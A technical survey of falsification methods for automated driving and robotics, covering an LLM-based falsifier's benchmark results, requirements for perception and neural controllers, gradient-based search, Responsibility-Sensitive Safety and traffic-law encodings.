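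In the running example, the critical time for "always gap above 2 m" is t = 3, when the gap is 2.4 m. For the brake-within-a-second formula, it is t = 2, because the outer "always" selects t = 1 and the score there comes from the braking one second later. To lower this score, a search should therefore prevent the hard braking at t = 2.

The speed limit AT1 shows how the critical time helps. In the near miss that scores 0.42, the throttle drops to zero after the third control point, at 16.7 s. The prompt samples the speed only every 8.3 s and misses the peak, but the critical time adds that the speed was 119.6 at 20 s. The throttle was therefore already closing before the peak. Keeping it open violates the limit, with a score of −0.21.

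Critical time has the same masking problem as the final score, because it leaves out every other instant and condition. When several instants tie, the program reports only the earliest.

### Which information helped

The study tested the four prompts with gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, in ten runs of at most 100 simulations each. The table shows how many runs succeeded and the mean number of simulations in those runs. CC3 and CC5 are requirements for the line of five cars.

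| Prompt | AT1 | AT6a | AT6b | CC3 | CC5 | NNx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP1: scores only | 9 (25.2) | 7 (42.6) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (14.7) | 10 (12.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| MP2: formula and names | 10 (1.4) | 9 (33.9) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (1.0) | 5 (59.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| MP3: output signals | 10 (1.4) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (1.0) | 4 (49.5) | 10 (1.0) |
| MP4: critical time | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.7) | 10 (9.3) | 10 (1.0) | 7 (29.0) | 10 (1.0) |

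For simple limits, nearly all of the gain comes from the names and the formula. The output signals matter more for AT6a and AT6b, which require a low speed if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. The search has to make the car fast while keeping the engine below 3,000 rpm, and the score alone does not show which of these two conditions was not met. Critical time brings a smaller improvement, and with ten runs, part of it could be chance.

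On CC5, the extra information made violations harder to find. With restarts after failed runs, the expected number of simulations per violation rises from 12 with MP1 to 159 with MP2 and 72 with MP4. Graded scores also misled one of the numerical search methods on CC5, which is a nested requirement. Apparently, a search guided by a plausible but wrong idea of how to violate a complicated formula can need more simulations than a search without one.

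### LLM-Falsifier against the other tools

For the main comparison, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used the full prompt and a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, on 21 requirements. They ranked tools by success rate, then by mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21, and on six it needed only one simulation in every run. The table compares some of the results with those of the best tool from ARCH-COMP 2025, which was FReaK on every requirement except CC5, where it was ARIsTEO, another surrogate-based tool. SC is the steam condenser with a recurrent neural network.

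| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | Best 2025 tool | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| AT51 | 0 | 10 (8.7) | 1 (923.0) |
| AT54 | 0 | 10 (2.4) | 3 (932.0) |
| AT6b | 10 (4.7) | 10 (6.2) | 10 (251.3) |
| NN | 1 (97.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| NNβ | 0 | 10 (30.9) | not tested |
| CC4 | 5 (58.6) | 10 (176.7) | 0 |
| CC5 | 10 (17.1) | 10 (31.4) | 10 (28.5) |
| CCx | 10 (9.0) | 10 (110.5) | 7 (338.1) |
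| SC | 0 | 10 (45.1) | not tested |

The paper lists 0 successes for random sampling on NNβ, NNx, F16 and SC, but Khandait and colleagues state that nobody ran it on these four in the free input format. Random sampling succeeded in eight of ten runs on NNx under the fixed format.

The study stopped each LLM-Falsifier run after 100 simulations to limit costs, but allowed the other tools 1,500. This lowers LLM-Falsifier's success rates and therefore its rank. It ranked third on CC4, but with restarts it would need about 159 simulations per violation on average, slightly fewer than FReaK's 177.

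On NN, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one run out of ten. The cap of 100 simulations does not explain this, because random sampling needs 38.6 simulations on average and should succeed within the cap in about 93% of runs. The language model's proposals were much worse than random ones on this neural controller.

The study attributes LLM-Falsifier's failures on AT51 and AT54 to the flat scores that gears produce. But AT52 and AT53 have the same kind of score, and LLM-Falsifier found violations of both within three simulations on average. The difference is probably how rare violations are. In this input format, random sampling needs about 4 simulations to find one on AT52 and 19 on AT53, compared with roughly 4,400 on AT54 and 14,400 on AT51. With a flat score and rare violations, the language model had little information to guide its search. FReaK found violations of AT51 and AT54 within nine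 simulations on average, which suggests that a model of the car's dynamics can provide the missing guidance. It also found a violation for the steam condenser in every run, although no combination of score and search method in the four-solver study had found one.

The approach needs fewer simulations, but it saves time mainly when simulations are slow. On the transmission, one round with gpt-5-mini took 81.8 s on average, so breaking AT6b took about six and a half minutes. Random sampling needs 251 simulations for the same result and would be faster if each took less than about 1.5 s.

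### Reasoning, memory or a lucky corner?

A numerical optimiser could falsify AT1 on its first simulation if it started with extreme inputs, because the counterexample, full throttle without braking, is one of only four ways to hold both inputs at an extreme value. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues argue that first-simulation success is essentially impossible for a purely numerical optimiser, which has no information at that point. Their argument holds for an optimiser that starts at random.

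The other five first-try successes may be similar. The hand-written objectives in ATheNA push the inputs towards the ends of their ranges on all six of these requirements. FalConN also begins with randomly chosen extreme values, because such inputs often break simple requirements quickly. On NNx, even the prompt without names or formula succeeded on the first attempt in all ten runs, so understanding the requirement cannot explain that result. FReaK also needed only one simulation on F16, in which a jet must avoid the ground. A search that tries the extreme inputs first would be a fairer baseline than uniform random sampling.

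The language model may also have seen the benchmarks during training. The benchmark models and formulas are public, and the report by Khandait and colleagues on the 2024 competition describes which inputs ATheNA's developers expected to violate each requirement. The LLM-Falsifier study does not test for this exposure. It found that adding names improved the results, but names such as "throttle" and "speed" could have helped the language model reason about a car, recognise a familiar benchmark, or both.

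The model's failures are evidence that it was not simply recalling published inputs. The published description for AT51 gives the first three throttle values as 35%, 0% and 50%, yet the model never falsified that requirement. AT1 hardly requires recall, since anyone who knows what a throttle does would try the same input. An open-source model, gpt-oss-20b, gave the same reasoning: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." However, the main results come from a different model, and a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

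An experiment could separate these explanations by running the same search on an unpublished system, once with meaningful signal names and once with neutral ones. The synthetic benchmarks added in 2025 are a partial test because their outputs have names with no physical meaning, such as b1 and b2. GLLMPro, another falsifier based on a language model, entered ARCH-COMP in 2026 with the original signal names in its prompts, so the same uncertainty applies to its results on the older benchmarks.

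## How are requirements stated for neural controllers and perception?

Nobody can write the requirement "the detector finds every pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. An STL predicate needs a function that turns the signals into a number, and here that function would have to determine whether an image shows a pedestrian, which is the problem engineers trained the detector to solve. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) identify the lack of an agreed definition of correctness as an especially difficult obstacle for learned perception. Searching all images is also infeasible, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers.

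In a simulator, every pedestrian's position is known, so a program can compare the detector's output with those positions. Someone still has to decide which pedestrians the detector must find. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ask in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* whether a classifier should recognise everything within range of the laser scanner or only objects above a certain size in pixels.

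### Requirements on the detector and on the car

A requirement can be component-level and apply only to the detector, for example "the detector never misses a visible pedestrian in more than two images in a row", or system-level and apply to the whole car, for example "the car never hits a pedestrian". A detector error violates this system-level requirement only if the car's response to the error leads to a collision.

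Suppose the camera in the running example takes ten images per second and the pedestrian is visible for 10 s, which gives 100 images. Each image at the start in which the detector misses the pedestrian delays braking by 0.1 s, during which the car travels another 0.8 m.

| Detector error | Images with pedestrian found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the first 2 images | 98% | Stops 0.8 m short |
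| Misses the first 4 images | 96% | Hits the pedestrian at 3.1 m/s |
| Misses 40 images after the pedestrian reaches the far pavement | 60% | Stops 2.4 m short |

The detector with the lowest detection rate causes no harm, while one that finds the pedestrian in 96% of the images causes a collision. The limit of two missed images in a row separates the first two cases correctly but rejects the third. Restricting the limit to pedestrians in the car's path would fix that, but the right limit also depends on the scene. If the pedestrian steps out 5 m further away, the detector can miss nine images and the car still stops 0.2 m short. A fixed limit on the detector is therefore too strict in some scenes or too lax in others.

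Component-level requirements are still useful because a collision doesn't show which part of the car failed, and a manufacturer that buys a detector needs requirements that the supplier must meet. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Its sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not classify her consistently, so the car could not predict her path.

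*Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* links the two levels by using a detector's confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each class for each other class, to compute the probability that the whole system meets its safety requirement. Such a calculation depends heavily on whether errors cluster. In the running example, contact occurs only if the detector misses at least the first three images. If it misses 10% of images independently, the chance of missing all three is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If it misses them because the pedestrian wears a dark coat, the second and third misses will probably follow the first, and the chance is closer to 1 in 10.

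### Searching only where an error would matter

Compositional falsification avoids defining a correct detector. It takes a system-level formula, works out in which scenarios a detector error could break it, and looks for errors there. The method of Dreossi and colleagues has five steps:

1. Replace the detector with a perfect one and find the scenarios that satisfy the formula.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong and do the same.
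3. Keep the scenarios that pass with the perfect detector and fail with the wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty.
4. Search the real detector for errors on images that belong to this region.
5. Simulate the complete system with those images.

The running example lies in the region of uncertainty because the car stops in time if the detector works and hits the pedestrian if it never responds. A scenario in which the pedestrian steps out 3 m ahead lies outside this region, because stopping from 8 m/s in that distance takes a deceleration of 10.7 m/s², more than the car's brakes can deliver. That scenario is also a counterexample, but a better detector would not prevent the collision.

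The first two steps take little computation because they need no images. In the study's main experiment, the search space shrinks to two numbers, the car's initial speed and its distance from an obstacle. However, a detector that is sometimes right may be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. A car that starts to change lanes when it sees an obstacle and then loses sight of it halfway could be worse off than a car that never saw it. The region of uncertainty would miss a scenario in which only such a mixture of right and wrong answers causes a collision.

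For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues describe each image by a few meaningful numbers instead of its pixels. A program pastes a car onto a picture of a desert road, and three numbers between 0 and 1 set the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. The search tries combinations of these numbers that are spread more evenly than random ones, then interpolates between the results to predict where the network fails.

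They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 such pictures. The interpolated map differed from AlexNet's output on 8.7% of 300 new pictures and from Inception-v3's on 17.3%, so the map can suggest errors but not confirm them. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but tended to miss one in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training pictures rarely showed a car there.

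### The emergency-braking experiment

Dreossi and colleagues connected AlexNet to a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. Radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 m away. Beyond that, the system relies on the camera and enters a warning mode when it detects an obstacle. The car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 m from a stationary car. The formula requires the gap between them to always stay above 0.

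The table lists the published results. The toolbox Breach computed the robustness of each run.

| Speed (mph) | Initial gap (m) | Picture of the stationary car | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Mid-road, dark | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | Mid-road, dark | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | Mid-road, dark | −24.38 |
| 27 | 45 | Moved to the right | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | Moved to the left | 12.41 |
| 24 | 35 | Harmless misclassification | 7.40 |
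| 25 | 45 | Harmless misclassification | 7.67 |
| 28 | 50 | Harmless misclassification | 9.93 |

The two runs with the car moved aside are the best evidence that the classifier caused the failures, because they have the same speed and distance as the failing runs and differ only in the picture.

The scores also show that robustness reveals little about a learned component. For this formula, robustness is the smallest gap, so −24.60 means that the simulated car went 24.6 m past the obstacle. Every listed run either passes by more than 7 m or fails by more than 23 m. Moving the obstacle slightly closer to the middle of the road may not change the score at all until the classifier suddenly misses it. The score gives a search little guidance there, but the separate search of the classifier does not depend on the score.

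The harm an error does also depends on the other components. Stopping from 25 mph within the radar's 30 m requires a deceleration of only about 2.1 m/s², so a better braking controller could probably have prevented a collision despite the same misclassification. An Inception-v3 error at 4.88 m had no effect because the system doesn't use the camera at that range. The car collided at 4 mph and above, just as it would have with a perfect classifier.

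The study doesn't run a plain falsifier on speed, distance and picture together, so it doesn't show how many simulations the five steps save.

A second experiment used a network trained on about 800 road images to recognise cows. It was 95% accurate on a validation set of about 200 images. The search varied the cow's position (by up to 4 m), its rotation and the amount of red in the image. Most of the misclassified images led to a collision in simulation, though the study gives no count.

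The formula in this experiment is flawed because it only requires the straight-line distance between the car and the cow to stay above 0. A distance is never negative, so neither is the robustness, and it reaches 0 only if the two positions coincide exactly. A falsifier that counts only negative scores as violations would never report a collision. Replacing the 0 with the distance at which the bodies touch would fix this.

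### Logics for objects in video

Component-level requirements need a different language, because they often concern every object in a video, and STL has no "for every". Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) works on the detector's output. For each image, this is a list of objects, each with an identity number, a class such as "cyclist", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a bounding box. Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent, sets out the logic. It adds two things to the usual operators:

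- "for every object" and "there is an object", which take the minimum and maximum score over the objects in an image
- variables that store the number of the current image, so that a formula can compare an object with itself later

*Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a summary of a research project, gives this example, where x and y are image numbers:

always, for every object id in image x: if class(x, id) = cyclist and confidence(x, id) > 0.7, then for every y from x to x + 5: class(y, id) = cyclist and confidence(y, id) > 0.6

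In words, if the detector classifies an object as a cyclist with fairly high confidence, it must keep classifying the same object as a cyclist, with at most slightly lower confidence, for the next five images.

The score follows the min-max rules. A comparison of confidences scores its margin, and a comparison of classes scores +∞ or −∞, because "cyclist" is no closer to "pedestrian" than to "car". Suppose the confidence is 0.8 in image x and never drops below 0.65 in the next five. The condition scores 0.1 and the consequence 0.05, so the formula scores max(−0.1, 0.05) = 0.05. If the detector instead calls the cyclist a pedestrian in one of the next five images, the consequence drops to −∞ and the formula scores max(−0.1, −∞) = −0.1. The size of this violation depends only on the confidence in image x. A falsifier that minimises this score can lower the detector's confidence step by step,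 but the score does not indicate that a change of class is near unless the confidence falls first.

The patent also gives a more lenient version, which accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. A sample video that failed the strict version satisfies this one. Whether the change is acceptable depends on the use. A car has to brake for both, but it would predict faster movement for a cyclist than for a pedestrian. Confusion of this kind contributed to the crash in Tempe.

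Hekmatnejad and colleagues' spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL) adds operations on areas of the image, such as the overlap of two bounding boxes. One of their formulas requires that if the detector is confident about an object away from the image's edges, and that object is missing from the next image, then another object is hiding it. Checking this requires no ground truth, since it only compares the detector's outputs with each other. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues make the same case for TQTL in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, where they used it to monitor the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet.

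### What monitoring found

Hekmatnejad and colleagues also applied the formula about hidden objects to the human labels in KITTI, a public collection of driving videos used to train and test perception systems. In 17 of the 21 sequences, they found objects labelled "largely occluded" inconsistently with the other labels. In one sequence of 390 images, the check took under two seconds and flagged three images. A detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would repeat any errors in them.

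They also ran SqueezeDet on six consecutive KITTI images, 0.04 s apart. It classified one object as a cyclist in the first two images and as a pedestrian in the third, which violates the requirement that an object keep its class until it disappears.

Such formulas usually assume that a separate program, the tracker, keeps the same identity number for each object. In the same six images, the box for pedestrian number 3 moves by about 350 pixels between the first and second images, and the two boxes do not overlap. But the second box has an 81% overlap with the box for pedestrian number 4 in the first image, so the identity numbers evidently changed. A formula requiring smooth movement would be violated here, and the tester would have to find out whether the detector or the tracker was at fault. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show how to match objects by overlapping boxes instead, though this makes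 the formula more complicated.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) states a smooth-movement requirement that each object's box overlap its own box in the previous image by at least 30%, but the printed formula is weaker. It requires only that, for every object in the current image, there is some object in the previous image such that *if* the two have the same number, their boxes overlap. Any previous object with a different number meets this condition automatically. Pedestrian number 3 would pass however little its boxes overlap, because the previous image also contains a car with number 1. Replacing "if" with "and" gives the intended meaning.

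PerceMon is a tool that checks such formulas while the car is driving. Its developers connected it to YOLO and a tracker in the simulator CARLA and staged situations in which detectors often fail, such as a cyclist on a dark road. They report computing times but not how often the detector failed. With ten objects in view, one check took about 0.6 milliseconds, far less than the 40 milliseconds between images at 25 images per second. The checking time grows exponentially with the number of objects a formula refers to at once.

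All these requirements test consistency, not correctness. A detector that never detects a pedestrian satisfies "once detected, a pedestrian stays detected" in every image. A falsifier that uses only consistency formulas would find no violations in that detector, so it also needs a system-level requirement or the true pedestrian positions from the simulator.

### Gradients through a neural controller

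Requirements are easier to state for neural controllers that receive a few numbers instead of images, because ordinary STL formulas over speed, distance or angle apply to them directly. These controllers also allow a faster search if the tester has access to the network's weights. The search can then use the chain rule to compute the gradient of the robustness with respect to the disturbance, through the controller, the vehicle and the formula.

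A controller with a single neuron is enough to show how this works. A car is 14 m from a pedestrian and drives at 8 m/s. The controller brakes with

braking = max(0, 8 − 0.5 × measured gap)

The disturbance is a sensor error e, equal to the measured gap minus the real gap, in metres. Each braking value holds for one second. The requirement is that the gap stays above 1 m for two seconds. The last three columns give the change in each quantity per metre of sensor error, starting from e = 0.

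| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Change in gap | Change in speed | Change in braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 7 | 4.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 2.25 | – | −0.94 | 0.875 | – |

The robustness is 1.875 − 1 = 0.875, and it falls by 0.94 for each metre of error. From this one simulation, we can predict that an error of about 0.93 m is enough to break the requirement. A second simulation with e = 1 confirms this, giving a robustness of −0.06. A program can compute the slopes for all dimensions from a single run, so the advantage over a black-box search grows with the number of dimensions.

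The gradient is only valid near the point where it is computed. When the measured gap is above 16 m, this neuron's output and slope are both 0, so a small change in the sensor error has no effect on the braking. With images, the chain must also pass through the program that draws them. Changing pixels directly avoids that, but may produce pictures that no camera would take. Varying only the three meaningful numbers of Dreossi and colleagues rules out such pictures, but misses any failure that depends on something else.

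Robotics researchers use the same derivatives for training. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) describes how smooth versions of minimum and maximum, together with a differentiable model of the robot's motion, give gradients of the robustness with respect to the robot's actions. Training changes the network to raise the robustness, while a falsifier keeps the network fixed and changes the disturbance to lower it.

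FalConN also follows gradients, but it computes them through its learned model of the whole system, so it doesn't need access to the network's weights. Its success on the neural magnet controller shows that gradients can be very effective on a small, smooth system, but it doesn't show how much they would help with a camera in the loop.

### Learned and classical controllers under the same formulas

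Gradients and graded scores both work best when the score changes gradually. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, provide some evidence on whether it does. They gave learned and classical controllers the same STL requirements and changed the systems around them, for instance by making a cart heavier or the wind stronger. For a pole balanced on a cart, the requirement was

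always (|angle| < C₁ and |position| < C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are fixed limits. For each change, an inner search looked for the trajectory with the lowest robustness. The table shows how many of 300 randomly chosen changes led to a violation, combining the study's three runs of 100. Reinforcement learning produced all the learned controllers.

| System | Classical controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
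| Pole on a cart | 27 (9%) | 66 (22%) |
| Lunar lander | 73 (24%) | 99 (33%) |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 (0.3%) | 55 (18%) |
| Water tank | 108 (36%) | 90 (30%) |
| Engine fuel control | 0 | 0 |

The learned controller failed more often on three systems and less often on one. The difference was largest for cruise control. The study tested only one controller of each kind per system, so better training might change the result.

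Maps of the scores suggest that learned controllers are harder to search because their scores tended to drop abruptly from safe to unsafe conditions, while those of classical controllers often declined smoothly. The learned cruise control, for example, lost its margin suddenly when the lead car's maximum acceleration passed a certain value. One exception was the classical controller for the pole, which had a flat score with a sudden drop at the edge. There, the search method CMA-ES gained little over random sampling.

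The study also combines a formula with a hand-written objective, each for a different purpose. The formula decides what counts as a violation, and the objective is the distance between the changed system and the normal one:

minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to robustness < 0

Here δ stands for the changed settings and δ₀ for the normal ones. Small changes are more likely in practice, so this resembles most-likely failure analysis, but uses distance instead of a probability model. On the learned cruise control, CMA-ES found violations at an average normalised distance of 0.21 to 0.37 from the normal settings, depending on the run, compared with 0.42 to 0.47 for random sampling. But random sampling found more violations in two of the three runs, because CMA-ES concentrated its simulations near the boundary between safe and unsafe changes.

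### Scenic and VerifAI

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote their own code to connect the scenario, the simulator and the score. Scenic and VerifAI offer a general way to do this. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes. A tester can write that a pedestrian stands 15 to 25 m ahead of the car at the right-hand kerb and sets off after 0 to 2 s, and the program generates concrete scenes that fit the description. VerifAI is a toolkit that picks values for the open quantities, runs the simulator, scores the trajectory and uses the score to pick the next values. The score can come from a temporal logic formula or a function the tester writes.

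Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues describe VerifAI as a search over abstract features, such as brightness, that affect a learned perception model connected to a classical controller. This generalizes the approach of Dreossi and colleagues. Fremont and colleagues used both tools to test their automated car with a hesitating pedestrian, so their track tests provide some evidence on how well counterexamples from these tools carry over to a real road.

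Because the scenario and the requirement are separate, a tester can run the same scene with "always gap above 2 m" and then with the brake-within-a-second formula, and see whether the two searches find different failures. The searches can still only find dangers that the scene description covers. If it leaves out rain, no formula or objective will find a failure that only happens in rain.

### Robots that follow instructions

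Newer robot policies take camera images and a plain-language instruction and output movements, so the requirement changes with every instruction. *STeP* (2026) expresses robot tasks in STL to make instructions to vision-language models precise. Its grammar includes "if A then B" as a separate operator because conditions are common in spoken instructions.

*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* gives a typical task formula, "reach the goal within five seconds and stay in the safe region throughout":

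eventually[0,5] (at goal) and always[0,5] (safe)

This formula works well for training, but a falsifier should treat its two halves separately. Suppose the robot gets 0.1 m inside the goal region and never comes closer than 0.3 m to the edge of the safe region. The score is min(0.1, 0.3) = 0.1, which depends only on the goal. A search that minimises it will probably find a robot that stops just short of its goal, and will report this as a counterexample although nobody was in danger. A robot that never moves also violates the formula. Using only the safety half directs the search towards unsafe movements, but a robot that never moves then passes.

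Yang and colleagues attacked a learned driving policy, and a hand-written reward could describe the failure because it was a collision. An instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" is harder to capture. A formula might require that within 30 s the cup is above the shelf, touches it and is no longer in the gripper. A simulator provides all three as signals. On a real robot, another perception model has to estimate them, and its errors can make a failed attempt look successful.

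Some words in an instruction have no obvious signal to measure, even in a simulator. "Carefully" could mean that the gripper moves at less than 0.2 m/s, or that the cup never tilts by more than 20 degrees, and a robot can satisfy one and violate the other. A tester can avoid part of the problem by keeping one formula and changing the instruction's wording. If the robot succeeds with "put the cup on the shelf" and fails with "the cup belongs on the shelf", the test has exposed a weakness in how the policy handles language. This works only if both instructions mean the same thing, which the formula cannot check.

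## How are traffic rules and several competing requirements encoded?

A requirement that describes the tested car's own duties, such as keeping a distance, giving way or stopping at a red light, is more useful than "never collide", which the car can violate even when it could not have prevented the crash. Engineers can write these duties as STL formulas or as extra terms in a hand-written objective. They soon have several requirements, and how they combine them affects which failures the search returns.

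### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that defines when an automated car shares the blame for a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye first published it in 2017. Its best-known part is the distance that a car must keep from the car in front:

d = max(0, vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) − u²/(2m))

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes at its maximum, m. The rear car accelerates at up to a during its reaction time of T seconds, then brakes at b or more. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

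If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with T = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and m = 8 m/s², the safe distance is

d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

A car that gets closer than this is not automatically at fault. From that moment, it may accelerate at up to a for T seconds, and then it must brake at b or more until the distance is safe again. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s when another car cuts in 10 m ahead at the same speed and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The front car stops after 25 m, which leaves the rear car 35 m to stop. The rear car keeps its speed for one second and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 70 m to stop, so it crashes even though it has met its duty under RSS. Braking at 8 m/s² after that second would not have prevented the crash either, because stopping would still have taken 45 m. Conversely, a car that follows 30 m behind another at 20 m/s without braking violates RSS even if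 nobody gets hurt.

RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too small.

### RSS as a formula

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, used an STL version of these rules to test a simulated car on a motorway. In simplified form, the rule for the rear car is:

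always (if the situation has just become dangerous, then (safe releases[0,T) acceleration ≤ a) and (safe releases[T,∞) acceleration ≤ −b))

"Safe releases ψ" means that ψ must hold at every instant of the interval until the situation is safe again. The score at each instant is the larger of ψ's current score and the best score of "safe" so far. The score of the whole expression is the smallest of these values.

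In the cut-in example, suppose the car's acceleration is 0 at first, −3 m/s² after one second and −5 m/s² after two, and the distance stays far too small. The margins are 2, −1 and 1. The score is −1 because the car braked 1 m/s² too gently after one second. If the distance were almost safe, its margin in metres could determine the score instead, so the formula has the usual problem of comparing quantities in different units.

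The study simulated a straight three-lane road with two other cars for 10 seconds per run. It compared RSS with a plain distance rule that the car must not come too close to the others. The table shows how many runs violated each rule.

| How the runs were chosen | Runs | Violate distance rule | Violate RSS | Violate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 594 | 229 | 210 |
| Search that minimises the distance score | 1,000 | 980 | 594 | 574 |
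| Search that minimises the RSS score | 350 | 300 | 58 | 57 |

In the random runs, the car complied with RSS in 384 of the 594 cases where it violated the distance rule. In 19 other runs, it kept its distance but violated RSS by responding wrongly. One random run violated RSS because the car accelerated too hard during its reaction time, then braked after it detected the car in front.

Surprisingly, when the search minimised the RSS score (last row), only 17% of runs violated RSS, compared with 23% of random runs and 59% when it minimised the plain distance score. The search may have kept returning to one kind of failure, because the predicate limiting acceleration during the reaction time determined the score in 35 of its 58 violations, compared with 33 of 229 violations in random runs. The result comes from a single run of simulated annealing, so it is weak evidence against RSS as a score.

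Two details of the study make the number of excused runs uncertain. As printed, the distance rule is violated only if the car is too close to both other cars at once, which is probably a mistake. The RSS settings also assume the front car brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s² while the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more. With these values, the safe distance between two cars at 20 m/s is 0, so the rule permits any following distance at that speed. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that they chose the values for demonstration. Realistic values would probably excuse fewer runs.

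### Blame as a term in the objective

A hand-written objective can include a term for fault. In 2019, Corso, Du and colleagues added driving knowledge to the reward in adaptive stress testing, because the original version tended to find crashes that the car could not avoid. Yang and colleagues based their attacker's reward on safety regions for a similar purpose.

A simple version is

c = miss distance − w × braking shortfall

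where the shortfall is the largest amount by which the car's braking fell below its duty. A blameless crash scores 0. A run in which the car brakes 3 m/s² too gently but stops 2 m short scores 2 − 3w. A crash with the same shortfall scores −3w, which is lower than both, so the term does steer the search towards crashes that are the car's fault.

But like other weighted sums, it can give a harmless run a lower score than a crash. With w = 1, the harmless run scores −1, while a crash with a shortfall of 0.5 m/s² scores −0.5. With a small w, blameless crashes score almost as low as other crashes.

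In STL, the tester can require that the car either never collides or always responds properly. A run violates this requirement only if the car crashes and also fails to respond properly at some point. The score is the larger of the two parts' scores. Of the random runs above, 210 would count as violations if the distance rule replaced "never collides". The combined requirement allows dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, whereas plain RSS counts it as a violation.

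### National traffic laws

Traffic law requires much more than keeping a distance. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) presents an STL-based language for writing these laws from the driver's point of view. Its built-in variables include the colour of the traffic light ahead, whether a stop line is within a given distance, and whether a pedestrian with right of way is ahead. The same formula therefore works on any map.

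Article 38 of the Chinese traffic regulations says that when the light is yellow, vehicles that have crossed the stop line can continue. LawBreaker's version has two parts, both of which must always hold:

- if the light is yellow and the car is on the line or in the junction, it moves within 2 time steps
- if the light is yellow and the line is at most 3.5 m ahead, the car stops within 3 time steps

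The numbers come from the researchers, not from the law. The first part also turns a permission to continue into a duty. The second part is too strict for a fast car. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 19 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s². If it is 3 m from the line when the light changes, it cannot stop before the line, but it violates the formula if it drives on.

Sun and colleagues examined 60 Chinese traffic laws. Their language could express 57, but they could test only 24 in the simulator, mainly because its maps lacked features such as railway crossings. One law they could not express requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff.

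A traffic law can usually be broken in several ways, and LawBreaker derives a separate target formula for each. From "always (if A or B then C)" it derives two targets, "eventually (A and not C)" and "eventually (B and not C)". A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates good test cases, then searches for runs that satisfy the targets. It scores each run against all remaining targets and removes those the run satisfies, so the search continues for the others after finding an easy violation.

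The list of targets can be incomplete. For "eventually (indicating and stopped)", the rules give the targets "never indicating" and "never stopped". A car that indicates while moving and then stops with its indicator off violates the law but meets neither target.

Apollo, Baidu's driving software, violated 14 of the 24 testable laws, and 173 of the generated test cases caused accidents. In one case, the car reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and crossed on red. In another, it rushed through on yellow although it had room to stop, and caused an accident. The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of other road users, so these failures come from its planning rather than its learned perception.

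### Predicates that reflect danger

Many of LawBreaker's variables are only true or false, so their scores stay constant until the value flips. A distance gives a graded score, but not always a meaningful one. If two cars are each 1 m from the edge of their lane, a distance-based predicate gives both the same margin, even if one is drifting towards the edge and the other away from it.

Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, replace this margin with a prediction. They simulate 1,000 possible manoeuvres of the car over the next 1.5 s and count how often the predicate keeps its current truth value. This fraction, P, is averaged over the manoeuvres and time steps. The score of a true predicate is

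(P − P_min)/(P_max − P_min)

where P_min and P_max are the smallest and largest values of P in a set of driving data. A false predicate gets the negative of the same expression, with its own limits. All scores therefore lie between −1 and 1 on this data, whatever the original units.

For the predicate "the two cars share a lane", P ranged from 0.19 to 0.99 while the predicate was true. If the cars still share a lane in 90% of the predictions, the score is 0.88. If one car is drifting away and they share a lane in only 40% of the predictions, the score is 0.26. The method needs only a yes/no test for each predicate, so nobody has to invent a margin for conditions such as "cuts in".

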